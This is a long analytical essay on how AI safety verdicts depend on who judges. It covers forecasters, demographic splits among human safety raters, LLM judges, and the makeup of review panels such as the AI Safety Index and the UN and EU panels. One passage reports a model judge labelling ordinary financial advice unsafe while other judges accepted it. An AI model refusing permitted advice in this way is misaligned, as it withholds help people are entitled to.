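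AI research has a similar gap between tests and ordinary work, and it affects who seems to have been right about "AI 2027", the scenario in which AI speeds up its own development. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took this as a sign that events were several months ahead of the scenario. Twelve days later, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the scenario with data on tasks inside OpenAI and Google, and found that the tasks AI could do with 80% reliability were more than 110 times as long in the scenario as at either company.

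These two comparisons can both be correct. AI may speed up research a great deal by doing many short tasks, even if it often fails at long, messy ones. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that on work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, none of six leading models met the standard the group expects of its employees. A reviewer who wants to know whether AI could replace a researcher should probably give more weight to results like Hong's, while one worried about a gradual loss of oversight might care more about the overall speed-up.

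### Why accuracy doesn't settle the dispute about safety

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. Accuracy therefore gave no clue about whether to believe the forecasters who were more worried about AI or those who were less worried. In the laboratory study, the 15 most accurate forecasters put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the full sample, which is a small difference given how much individual estimates varied.

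People who expect more from AI aren't always more worried about it either. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics gave AI a better chance than the worried group did of solving a famous mathematical problem by 2030. If the study's judges accept the Riemann proof, the sceptics will score better on that question, but that would hardly show that they are right about extinction.

Forecasts of disaster are very hard to score in the meantime. In 2022, both groups put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 well below 1%, so if 2030 passes without one, the likelihood ratio will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.003 to 1. The tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one. But that would again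 be evidence about who understands AI's progress, and people who agree about its progress could still disagree about whether developers can keep such a system under control.

For an AI's capability to cause harm, someone usually has to want to misuse the AI, get past its safeguards and carry out the rest of the plan. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) treats it as an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much an AI's abilities would help with a particular step in a cyberattack. The same doubt applies to technical experts, who may know what a model can do but not know much about criminals.

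A group's record can also become outdated as its members learn. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute's panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose by 0.20 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose by 0.39 to 7.89. By the second survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to handle 8-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Superforecasters underestimated AI in 2022, but that may no longer be a good reason to ignore their forecasts.

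### What a reviewer who underestimates AI gets wrong

A reviewer who underestimates AI is likely to accept weak evidence that a model can't do something dangerous. If she thinks a capability is five years away, a low score will look like confirmation, and she may not ask whether the testers gave the model the right tools or enough time. She may also choose tests so easy that they can't distinguish a capable model from a dangerous one, or skip a test because the result seems obvious.

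A reviewer who underestimates a model's abilities could also accept a risk she would otherwise reject. In the institute's biosecurity study, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. A reviewer who trusts those figures and tolerates at most one percentage point of added risk would approve a model she believed was well below the virologists' level and reject one she knew had reached it. Her threshold and her beliefs about epidemics would be the same in both cases.

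Underestimating AI can delay safeguards too. The same experts thought the annual risk would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They expected it to fall to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These measures take time to introduce, but a reviewer who expects the capability in the 2030s has little reason to demand them now.

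Another mistake can hide this one. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous ability and a 10% chance of disaster if it does, so her overall estimate is 1%. If the model certainly has the ability but would then have only a 1% chance of causing disaster, the true risk is also 1%, and her verdict may be sound even though both of her assumptions are wrong. But once a test shows that the model has the ability, she will raise her estimate to 10%, ten times too high. To correct it, she would need evidence about how often the ability leads to harm, such as a trial like Active Site's. A better record of predicting benchmark scores would not supply that evidence.

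## Does a rater's background change which AI answers count as unsafe?

Developers judge whether a model is safe partly from many thousands of labels that paid raters give to individual answers. These labels are easier to study than release decisions, because researchers can show one answer to a hundred people and count how many label it unsafe.

### What a majority vote hides

Typically, three to five raters label each answer, and the majority's choice becomes the "gold" label, which is then treated as correct. For *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues collected 40 ratings for each of 990 conversations between people and a chatbot. In about a quarter of the conversations, "safe" and "unsafe" each received between 15 and 25 votes.

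A small panel can easily miss a split in opinion. If people are evenly divided on whether a conversation is safe, three raters drawn at random will still be unanimous a quarter of the time. The developer would then record the conversation as a clear case, although another three raters could all reach the opposite verdict.

Google researchers released these ratings and a second set as DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety). *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on the second set, which covers 350 conversations where people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers had 123 Americans rate every conversation, then dropped 19 raters for careless work, which left 104.

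Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and other policy violations, and a single "yes" made that rater's rating of the conversation "unsafe". Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

"Unsafe" is therefore a very broad label, covering both a chatbot that promotes a brand and one that encourages violence. The single-"yes" rule also magnifies the effect of mistakes. A rater who wrongly answers "yes" to a random 2% of questions would label about 28% of harmless conversations unsafe.

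### A conversation that split 104 raters

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation from this set in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and eight were unsure.

Only 36% of White raters (9 of 25) called the AI's answer unsafe, compared with 70% of Black raters (16 of 23). Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racist violence have made Black Americans more sensitive to the subject. Some of the other raters may not have recognised the reference, in which case they saw a polite answer to an odd remark.

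A developer could ask five raters and take the majority's verdict. The chance that the majority labels the conversation "unsafe" is about 25% if the five come from a large pool of people who vote as the White raters did, about 83% if the pool votes as the Black raters did, and about 66% if it votes as the whole group of 104 did.

This example isn't typical, because Homan and colleagues picked it to show how far raters can disagree. The groups are also small, so the 34-point gap between them has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 7 to 60 percentage points.

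### Combinations of age, gender and ethnicity

To look for patterns across all of DICES, Homan and colleagues analysed 1,340 conversations and 252 raters with multilevel models. A simple comparison of averages would treat 350 ratings from one strict person as 350 independent pieces of evidence about that person's ethnic group. A multilevel model avoids this by giving every rater and every conversation a level of its own. In simplified form,

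rating = overall level + rater's strictness + conversation's riskiness + effects of background.

Ethnicity alone had no clear effect once the other characteristics were held constant. This is compatible with the split over the lynching remark. If one group is stricter about racist violence and another about something else, their averages can match even though they disagree about many individual conversations.

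Verdicts differed for some combinations of race and gender. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to find a conversation unsafe, while East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to find one unsafe. The severity of the content also affected some groups' verdicts more than others'. For Indigenous raters, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" label rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 percentage points for White raters.

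Only ten raters were Indigenous, however, so a few individuals could have produced that result. Homan and colleagues also report that Indigenous raters without a college education were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to call content unsafe, but the 95% interval, 0.79 to 15.71, includes 1, which would mean no difference. They contradict themselves on age, linking greater age to fewer "safe" ratings in one passage and reporting in another that younger raters were more likely to choose "unsafe".

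Allowing for combinations of raters' characteristics barely improved the model's predictions, raising the share of variation in ratings that it explained from 28.1% to 29.7%. Both figures include differences between the study's three phases, the last of which used a new set of conversations, so background alone explains less. The combinations may help an organiser notice whose views a panel lacks, but they don't reliably predict how any one person will rate a conversation.

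### When experts and ordinary raters disagree

Google's in-house safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues found that the experts rated 30% of them (about 105) unsafe but most ordinary raters rated them safe. The opposite happened with 4% (about 14).

Part of this gap may come from how the votes were counted. Labels followed the majority, so a conversation that 45% of the ordinary raters considered unsafe was still labelled "safe". The experts also write the rating guidelines, so they probably recognise a violation more readily than someone who has just read the rules.

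In a later study of AI-generated images, experts were less strict than other raters. For *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) showed about 1,000 images, with the prompts that produced them, to 630 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. A quarter of the images were safe according to most experts but unsafe according to these raters.

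The experts and the ordinary raters disagreed most about social bias, where ordinary raters objected to images that the experts did not. One rater complained about a stereotyped picture, saying that "a secretary does not have to be a woman". The experts objected to some violent images that the ordinary raters accepted.

The 25% figure is probably higher than it would be for ordinary images. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) describe in more detail what appears to be the same data, now called DIVE. They favored images that had already divided people, giving top priority to those that two of five experts had called unsafe. They also asked each rater how harmful an image was to the rater and to others, and used the higher score. Neither choice obviously explains why bias caused more disagreement than sex or violence did.

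Nobody recorded the experts' backgrounds. Their training in the company's policy may have led them to overlook stereotypes, or they may have come from groups that the stereotypes rarely affect.

In the 2025 paper, the researchers also simulated a change of panel by repeatedly drawing five ratings of each image from one ethnic group and five from everyone else, then counting the images that usually got opposite verdicts. Panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters each flagged for bias 24 to 28 images that the other panels passed, or about 6% of the 450 images in the bias category. This effect is much smaller than the lynching example suggests, but it might still matter to a developer that generates millions of images.

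### Is it background or belief?

DICES recorded raters' ethnicity but not their politics or values, so a gap between two ethnic groups could reflect beliefs more common in one of them. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured both ethnicity and beliefs by asking 641 Americans to rate 15 social media posts and then answer questions about their attitudes.

Five of the posts were hostile to Black people. The table shows how strongly various characteristics of the raters were associated with how offensive they found those five posts. The last column is the square of the correlation. The correlation for race is converted from the paper's measure of the gap between Black and White raters.

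| Rater's characteristic | Correlation with offensiveness rating | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 20% |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | −0.39 | 16% |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 14% |
| Being Black rather than White | about 0.10 | about 1% |

These shares overlap, since people who hold one of these beliefs often hold others. The first row is also partly circular. The scale for racist beliefs measures attitudes such as denying that racial inequality exists, and someone who denies it will see little wrong with a post that denies it too. The result for free speech is more informative, because a person could defend the right to publish a post and still find it very offensive.

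Conservative raters were stricter than liberals on some kinds of posts. They found swearing more offensive, and in a second study of 571 posts they gave higher offensiveness ratings to posts in African American English. A panel's politics can therefore change which posts it flags as well as how many. In the first study, raters' race made no significant difference to how offensive they found the dialect, although Sap and colleagues had expected it to.

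This evidence concerns social media posts rather than AI answers, and only in the United States. But it suggests that an organiser who recruits for ethnic balance could still get a panel that mostly shares one political outlook. Even after screening for political diversity, Sap and colleagues had about twice as many liberal raters as conservative ones.

### Letting the developer choose the jury

If raters disagree for reasons like these, a developer has to decide whose labels to follow. Developers who use a majority vote make that decision without anyone noticing. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a system in which the developer chooses openly by specifying who should sit on a jury of 12.

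The system learns from a large set of online comments how each rater tends to vote. For a new comment, it draws jurors who fit the developer's specification, predicts each one's rating and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports a typical verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, a standard model that predicts one score for everybody missed individual raters' scores by an average of 0.90. Adding information about each rater's groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding information about the individual reduced it further to 0.61. The second reduction was more than twice as large as the first, which is further evidence that people in the same group often rate toxicity differently.

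Gordon and colleagues then had online moderators design juries. They could analyse the juries of 16 moderators, in which the share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times that in the original pool, which was 74% White. Most of these moderators said they wanted diversity or fairness, and many gave extra seats to groups that the sample comments attacked. Their juries reversed the standard model's verdict on whether a comment was toxic for 14% of comments.

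Some of that 14% may be unrelated to who was on the jury, because the study compared two different kinds of model, and the jury system was also more accurate at predicting the ratings of an unselected group. A cleaner test would run the same system with the original mix of raters and then with the moderators' mix. The jurors are also simulated, rather than real people who read the comment.

A visible choice of jury can still be unfair. A developer who wants fewer answers labelled unsafe could use the same controls to look for a lenient jury. But anyone who saw the specification could object to it, which is hard when the jury is whoever signed up for the work.

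### Language models as safety judges

Developers and researchers now often use language models instead of human raters to label the answers, because it is cheaper and faster. These models are trained on human writing and labels, so they may reproduce some people's judgements better than others'.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared how 23 openly available models and human raters scored texts for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy. When the researchers didn't specify whose view they wanted, the models' ratings were on average closer to those of White raters than to those of Black or Asian raters, and closer to those of college-educated raters than to those of raters with less education. For models trained to follow instructions, the gap between White and Black raters was equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings by one step on a five-point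 scale. There was almost no gap between men and women.

Telling these models to answer as a member of a particular group often made their answers less like that group's. Asking for a Black rater's view of offensiveness moved the answers further from those of real Black raters. Black raters did find the texts more offensive than average, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Asking for a woman's view raised them by 0.039, although real women's ratings were almost the same as the average. The models seem to have learned a stereotype that these groups take offence easily.

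Rastogi and colleagues had more success with images. Naming a demographic group in the instruction raised the correlation between a small Google model's scores and that group's ratings from about 0.02 to 0.23. But the improvement was similar for every group, so the longer instruction may have helped the model at the task overall. A correlation of 0.23 is also too weak for the model to replace human raters.

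#### Do several models make a diverse panel?

Using several different models might seem to solve the problem. In a project for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave the same AI answers to six judges from five companies and Google's open Gemma family. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

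α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On whether answers about violence, crime and similar subjects were safe, alpha was 0.60 in English. On answers that gave advice in regulated fields such as finance, or made automated decisions about people, it was −0.04.

The judges gave matching labels 74% of the time on the second kind of answer. That is about what chance would produce if 85% of all labels are "safe", because two labels picked at random would then match about 75% of the time.

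Much of the disagreement came from one judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which labelled most of these answers unsafe. Its stated reason was that an AI should not give such advice in a regulated field. The other judges mostly accepted the answers. A developer could therefore get a very different safety score by choosing a different judge, just as it could with a different human panel. The judges were mostly small or older models, and newer ones may agree more.

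A panel of models can disagree in this way and still make many of the same mistakes. On tasks other than safety, nine model judges were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 2026), and ten were equivalent to about 3.5 (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026). In the second study, using models from different families did not remove the shared errors.

### Which disagreements are mistakes?

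Claude Haiku's objection to financial advice is a disagreement about values, or at least policy. Two raters can understand the same answer equally well and label it differently because one wants people to have free advice and the other wants only licensed professionals to give it. Neither label is correct until somebody decides the rule, and averaging the two produces a rule that nobody chose.

Other disagreements are errors that no set of values could justify. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a case in which Google's Gemini judge labelled the Hindi translation of an answer unsafe because it lacked warnings, but labelled the English original safe although it lacked them too. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports that model judges comparing two answers for safety can favour one because of the order they appear in.

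Raters also contradict themselves. Nineteen raters took part in both rounds of the first DICES study, four months apart. Aroyo and colleagues found that 11 of them changed at least ten of their answers to the same questions, and one changed 3,199. Ten changes among thousands of answers could be slips, but 3,199 suggests carelessness or a very confusing task.

Removing careless raters can also remove honest dissenters. Homan and colleagues treated an unusually high rate of disagreement with other raters as one warning sign of carelessness, but a sincere minority view can produce the same pattern. They therefore checked the flagged raters' answers by hand before excluding anyone. The DICES team acknowledges that it still cannot fully separate sincere beliefs from rater error and poor task design.

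Asking the same rater again will expose random slips, but not a mistake the rater makes every time. Supplying the missing information before asking again would help identify those repeated mistakes. If researchers explained what a lynching tree was to the raters who had called that conversation safe, some would probably change their label. Those who understood the reference and still called the reply safe would be applying a different standard.

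## Who sits on the panels that judge AI today?

A company, or AI as a whole, normally gets only one panel of reviewers, unlike a single AI answer. None of the bodies described here has given the same evidence to two panels with different members. We can therefore see from a list of members which views were represented, but not whether other members would have reached a different verdict.

### The AI Safety Index

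The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, chose the seven reviewers for its AI Safety Index and says it did so based on their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. They include Stuart Russell, who has warned about advanced AI for years, and David Krueger, who initiated a well-known 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. None of the seven is known for arguing that fears of catastrophe are exaggerated.

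The institute's staff gather the evidence from company documents, benchmark scores, news reports and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered in 2026. Reviewers grade the domains that match their expertise and decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. The institute averages their grades into six domain scores, then averages those into an overall score.

Anthropic came first in the Summer 2026 edition with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI got 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers agreed, but the reviewers' published comments suggest they sometimes didn't. On whistleblowing at three companies, for example, some reviewers found too little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation.

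The letter grades depend on small differences. The institute seems to round scores down, and a B- starts at 2.7, so Anthropic missed it by 0.04. If all seven reviewers had graded every domain, and one had marked Anthropic one step (0.3) higher in each, its score would have risen by 0.3/7, or about 0.043. That would have been enough for a B-, and the headline that no company scored above a C+ would have been false. Not every reviewer graded every domain, so one person could have had more influence in some of them.

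OpenAI's apparent decline is just as fragile. The institute's scorecard shows it falling from C+ to C since the previous edition, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02, on a panel with one new member and a set of indicators with two new ones. (Elsewhere in the same document, the institute still gives OpenAI a C+.)

The organiser's choice of domains also affects the scores. Existential safety, which covers a company's plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities, counts for a sixth of the overall score. Its four indicators therefore weigh as much together as the nine on current harms. A reader who considers existential risk too speculative could leave that domain out. Recalculated from the published scores, Anthropic's overall score would then be between 2.85 and 2.93 (a B-), and OpenAI's between 2.40 and 2.48 (a C+). The top four companies would stay in the same order.

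Another reason the ranking is probably more reliable than the grades is that a strict reviewer lowers all the scores without changing their order.

Two of the 37 indicators are closely tied to the institute. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey. The other is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe. A company that disagrees with the statement can't do well on that indicator, however careful the company is, though reviewers are free to give the indicator little weight.

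Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a Future of Life Institute summary of the results. His comment doesn't show that the grades were low because people like him gave them. He might be harsh because he has read the evidence, and nobody outside the institute knows what grades he gave. The institute does concede that panelists' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments".

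### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have more say over who advises on the International AI Safety Report, but little say over its content. Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the project after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page. Bengio is one of the most prominent scientists warning about catastrophic risks from AI. The second edition had an advisory panel with one nominee each from 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

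More than half of the 31 nominees on the UK government's July 2025 membership list for the *International AI Safety Report* worked for governments or intergovernmental bodies. Japan nominated a Sony executive, and China nominated Yi Zeng, who is also one of the seven reviewers for the AI Safety Index.

A team of more than 30 people read the published research and wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A separate advisory panel of senior researchers, civil society organisations and 18 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then commented on a draft. The panel gave "technical feedback only" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and the writers decided which comments to accept.

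Under the rules set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair had the final decision on the first edition's scope, writers and wording. If a panel member disagreed with a near-final draft, the chair had to offer to record the differing view in a footnote or an appendix. The 29 governments could therefore have objections recorded but couldn't block any wording, so the writers' worldviews shape the report more than those of the governments' nominees.

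The writers and advisers didn't all share Bengio's outlook. Sayash Kapoor, who argues that AI is a "normal technology", was one of the writers, and his co-author Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. Eli Lifland, who helped write the much more alarming "AI 2027", informally reviewed material. Readers can't see who won which argument because the report is written on behalf of the whole team.

Bengio and colleagues also limited the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI's capabilities, dropping the first edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. They said they made the change after extensive consultation, and that other bodies, including the new UN panel, would cover broader concerns.

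### The United Nations panel

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN's panel, according to the United Nations' FAQ. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed all 40 in February 2026. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, with no more than two members of any nationality. In March the members elected two co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa.

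A panel can include many nationalities and still draw heavily on a few kinds of employer. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists two Americans, but six members of other nationalities hold posts at American universities, including those from Iran, Senegal and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Five members work for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank, and at least three others helped found smaller AI companies. Most members are computer scientists, but the panel also includes a philosopher and an expert on children's rights.

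The United Nations' scientific panel on AI had three months to produce its first report. It met in person once, for three days, and online more than 60 times. Its members synthesised existing research and ran no tests of their own. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) presents a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. The report doesn't say which members disagreed about what, although the panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement.

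The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed including notes of dissenting opinions. But governments couldn't agree on detailed rules and left the working methods of the UN's AI panel vague, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. By contrast, a plenary of member states decides the UN climate panel's rules on conflicts of interest and on preparing reports.

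#### Criticism of the report

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed criticism a week after the report, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They objected that the panel had smoothed over its disagreements and had not published its members' declarations of interest. The panel's funders were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry, but the panel did not disclose how much they gave or on what conditions.

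Tucker and colleagues also thought the report emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covered the harms of existing systems in less depth. They noted that this emphasis matched the research of some of the panel's most prominent members, but didn't claim that those members had caused it. They objected that the panel hadn't explained how it ranked topics, so readers couldn't tell whether the ranking reflected the evidence or the panel's membership.

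That is a fair complaint, but the imbalance is debatable. The executive summary's discussion of risks starts with AI-generated child sexual abuse material, deepfakes and deaths linked to flattering chatbots before turning to catastrophe. The panel also devoted whole sections to human rights, children, jobs and language.

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objected instead that the panel's definition of AI left out the people who design and train it, apparently in an attempt to be neutral. The panel may have removed anything contentious so that all 40 members could accept the definition. If so, the omission resulted from the need for consensus rather than the choice of members.

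In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties are a good reason to publish the declarations, but they are weak evidence about the report's content, partly because it isn't obvious what such a donor would want it to contain. Someone who has funded both an AI company and research into AI's dangers could be pleased by either an alarming report or a reassuring one.

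### The European Union's panel

The EU's scientific panel has the strictest published rules on conflicts of interest and the most direct route to a regulator. The European Commission (2025) set its size at 60 in a public call for experts, and appointed the members on June 1, 2026. The panel must include at least one expert from each EU country and no more than three from any one country, and at least 80% of members must come from the EU and its close partners, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

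Members of the European Commission's panel of AI experts serve two-year terms, during which they can't be employed by a provider of general-purpose AI models or have a contract with one. Their declarations of interest are public. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk, they can send the EU's AI Office a "qualified alert", and the office has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

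These rules cover employers and countries, but not beliefs. The Institute for Technology and Humanity announced that five of the 60 members are current or former members of one research centre in Cambridge, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. One of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, now chairs the panel (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The five can disagree with each other and can't outvote the other 55, but they have probably read many of the same papers and discussed them together.

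The panel first met in person on November 23, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, so it is too early to judge its verdicts. Things to watch are how often members send alerts and whether the AI Office acts on them.

### METR and Anthropic

Anthropic invites METR to review a report, METR's own staff do the review, and METR publishes the result under its own name. Governments don't appoint any of the reviewers.

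METR's mixed verdicts in 2026 don't suggest a reviewer that wanted only to please Anthropic. It faulted Anthropic's argument in May, and in November it suggested that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. The November verdict was milder, but that doesn't show that METR had become more lenient, since Anthropic had had six months to write a better report.

METR's independence has limits. Anthropic controls access and redactions, which gives METR a reason to be polite and may leave readers unable to check the evidence behind a reassuring claim. People who choose to work at METR are also probably more worried about dangerous AI than most engineers are. The first influence should make METR's reviews more lenient and the second should make them stricter, but nobody has measured either, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

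The AI Safety Index's reviewers were bothered that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had offered to pay some of their outside testers. METR's work on Mythos 5.2 avoided this problem because it was unpaid. The Index's reviewers also complained that Anthropic had "no independent audit". A review of selected sections, on terms the developer has agreed to, is less than an audit, even if the reviewer is honest and skilled.

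### How the US institute's question changed

A government can change what a reviewing body looks for without replacing any of its staff. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

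Under voluntary agreements with companies, the centre was to keep testing models for demonstrable dangers, such as help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. It was also to look for security flaws and malign influence in foreign AI systems, and to resist foreign regulation that might burden American companies. The old institute's aims had included individual rights and public safety as well as national security.

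A model might treat job applicants unfairly but be useless to a hacker. An evaluator at the old institute could have called it unsafe, while the same person at the new centre might have no reason to test it for unfairness. Anyone comparing the two bodies' verdicts would have to account for what each one tests before attributing differences to their staff.

The United States' role in international reviews has also shrunk. In July 2025 a Commerce Department lawyer was still listed as the American nominee to the International AI Safety Report's panel, but the United States isn't among the 29 countries that nominated members for the 2026 edition. American researchers remain well represented, though, because many of the report's writers work at American universities.

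The most forceful American verdict of 2026 came from the Commerce Department rather than a panel. In June the department used an export-control order to make Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Tucker and colleagues point out that the suspension lasted 18 days and that officials imposed and reversed it at their own discretion.

### A small field that supplies many panels

Several people are involved in more than one panel. At least four of the UN panel's 40 members have also worked on or advised the International AI Safety Report, including Bengio, who chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. Two of the AI Safety Index's seven reviewers, Russell and Zeng, have also worked on or advised the report. Two more of the seven, Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, are members of Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. Mila also provides part of the International AI Safety Report's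 secretariat and says several members of its community contributed to the UN report.

The two international reports even share the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice governments face between acting before the evidence is in and risking acting too late. The idea may well be right, but a minister who finds it in both reports hasn't heard it from two independent sources.

The field is also divided between AI safety researchers, in the narrow sense, who focus on the risk of losing control of advanced systems, and AI ethics researchers, who focus on bias and other harms from existing ones. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one community. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two communities.

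How striking the 80% is depends on the relative sizes of the two communities. If they were equal and people chose co-authors at random, half of all collaborations would stay within one community. If one community had 80% of the people, random choice would put the figure at 68% (0.8² + 0.2²). The concentration of links between the communities is more telling, because an organiser who wants someone fluent in both literatures has few people to choose from and will probably invite the same ones as everybody else.

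Funding is concentrated too. In late 2024, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, through Open Philanthropy. His estimate excludes government and company money. A funder this large can influence who sits on panels without telling anyone what to conclude. If its staff consider some research questions more promising, people who ask those questions will find it easier to stay in the field, where organisers will later look for "leading experts".

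This evidence describes the pool. It is a reason to expect reviewers' errors to be correlated, but it doesn't measure the correlation.

### Too worried about catastrophe, or too close to industry?

Critics say safety panels care too much about hypothetical catastrophes and too little about people whom AI is harming now. Critics also say that reviewers who work for AI companies, or need their cooperation, go too easy on those companies.

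The first charge has some merit. The International AI Safety Report dropped bias and privacy, and the AI Safety Index gives existential safety a sixth of the marks. The usual reply, that other bodies cover present harms, holds only if those bodies cover them well. Bengio and colleagues had pointed to the UN panel, but Tucker and colleagues thought it gave present harms too little space.

Reviewers for the AI Safety Index also often complain about present harms. One said the companies' focus when testing for dangerous abilities was "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". Others marked companies down over chatbots and suicide, sexualised images of children, and military work. xAI got an F for current harms and a D- for risk assessment. The institute behind the index admits that its benchmarks probably understate real harm and says it wants to cover more of it.

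The evidence for the charge of leniency is weaker. Several of the UN panel's 40 members work for companies that develop or sell AI, or helped found one, but the panel's report warns that a few firms have too much power and that nobody can reliably control highly autonomous systems. The members with company ties may have softened passages that others wanted to make harsher, but nobody outside the panel can tell without the drafts or a record of dissent.

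The two supposed faults can also have the same source. Tucker and colleagues criticised the UN panel for relying on evidence from developers and groups close to them, such as benchmark scores and estimates of how quickly AI is becoming able to do longer tasks. A panel that takes those figures at face value could be accused of trusting industry, and because the figures mostly show rapid progress, it would also have more reason to worry about catastrophe.

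Comparing the AI Safety Index with METR doesn't show that membership shaped their verdicts, because they answered different questions. The Index, which has worried reviewers, assessed whether companies' practices are good enough and gave low grades. METR, which works closely with Anthropic, assessed whether one set of models had been likely to cause a catastrophe through automated research and called the risk low. Someone could consistently give Anthropic a C+ for its practices and agree with METR about that risk.

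A proper comparison would hold the evidence and the question fixed. The Future of Life Institute publishes the grading sheets its reviewers used, which makes this fairly easy. Another organisation could give the same sheets to seven equally qualified people who think the danger is overstated, and see how much the grades changed. Ideally it would use more than one panel of each kind, to allow for differences between individuals.

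### The statement against Anthropic

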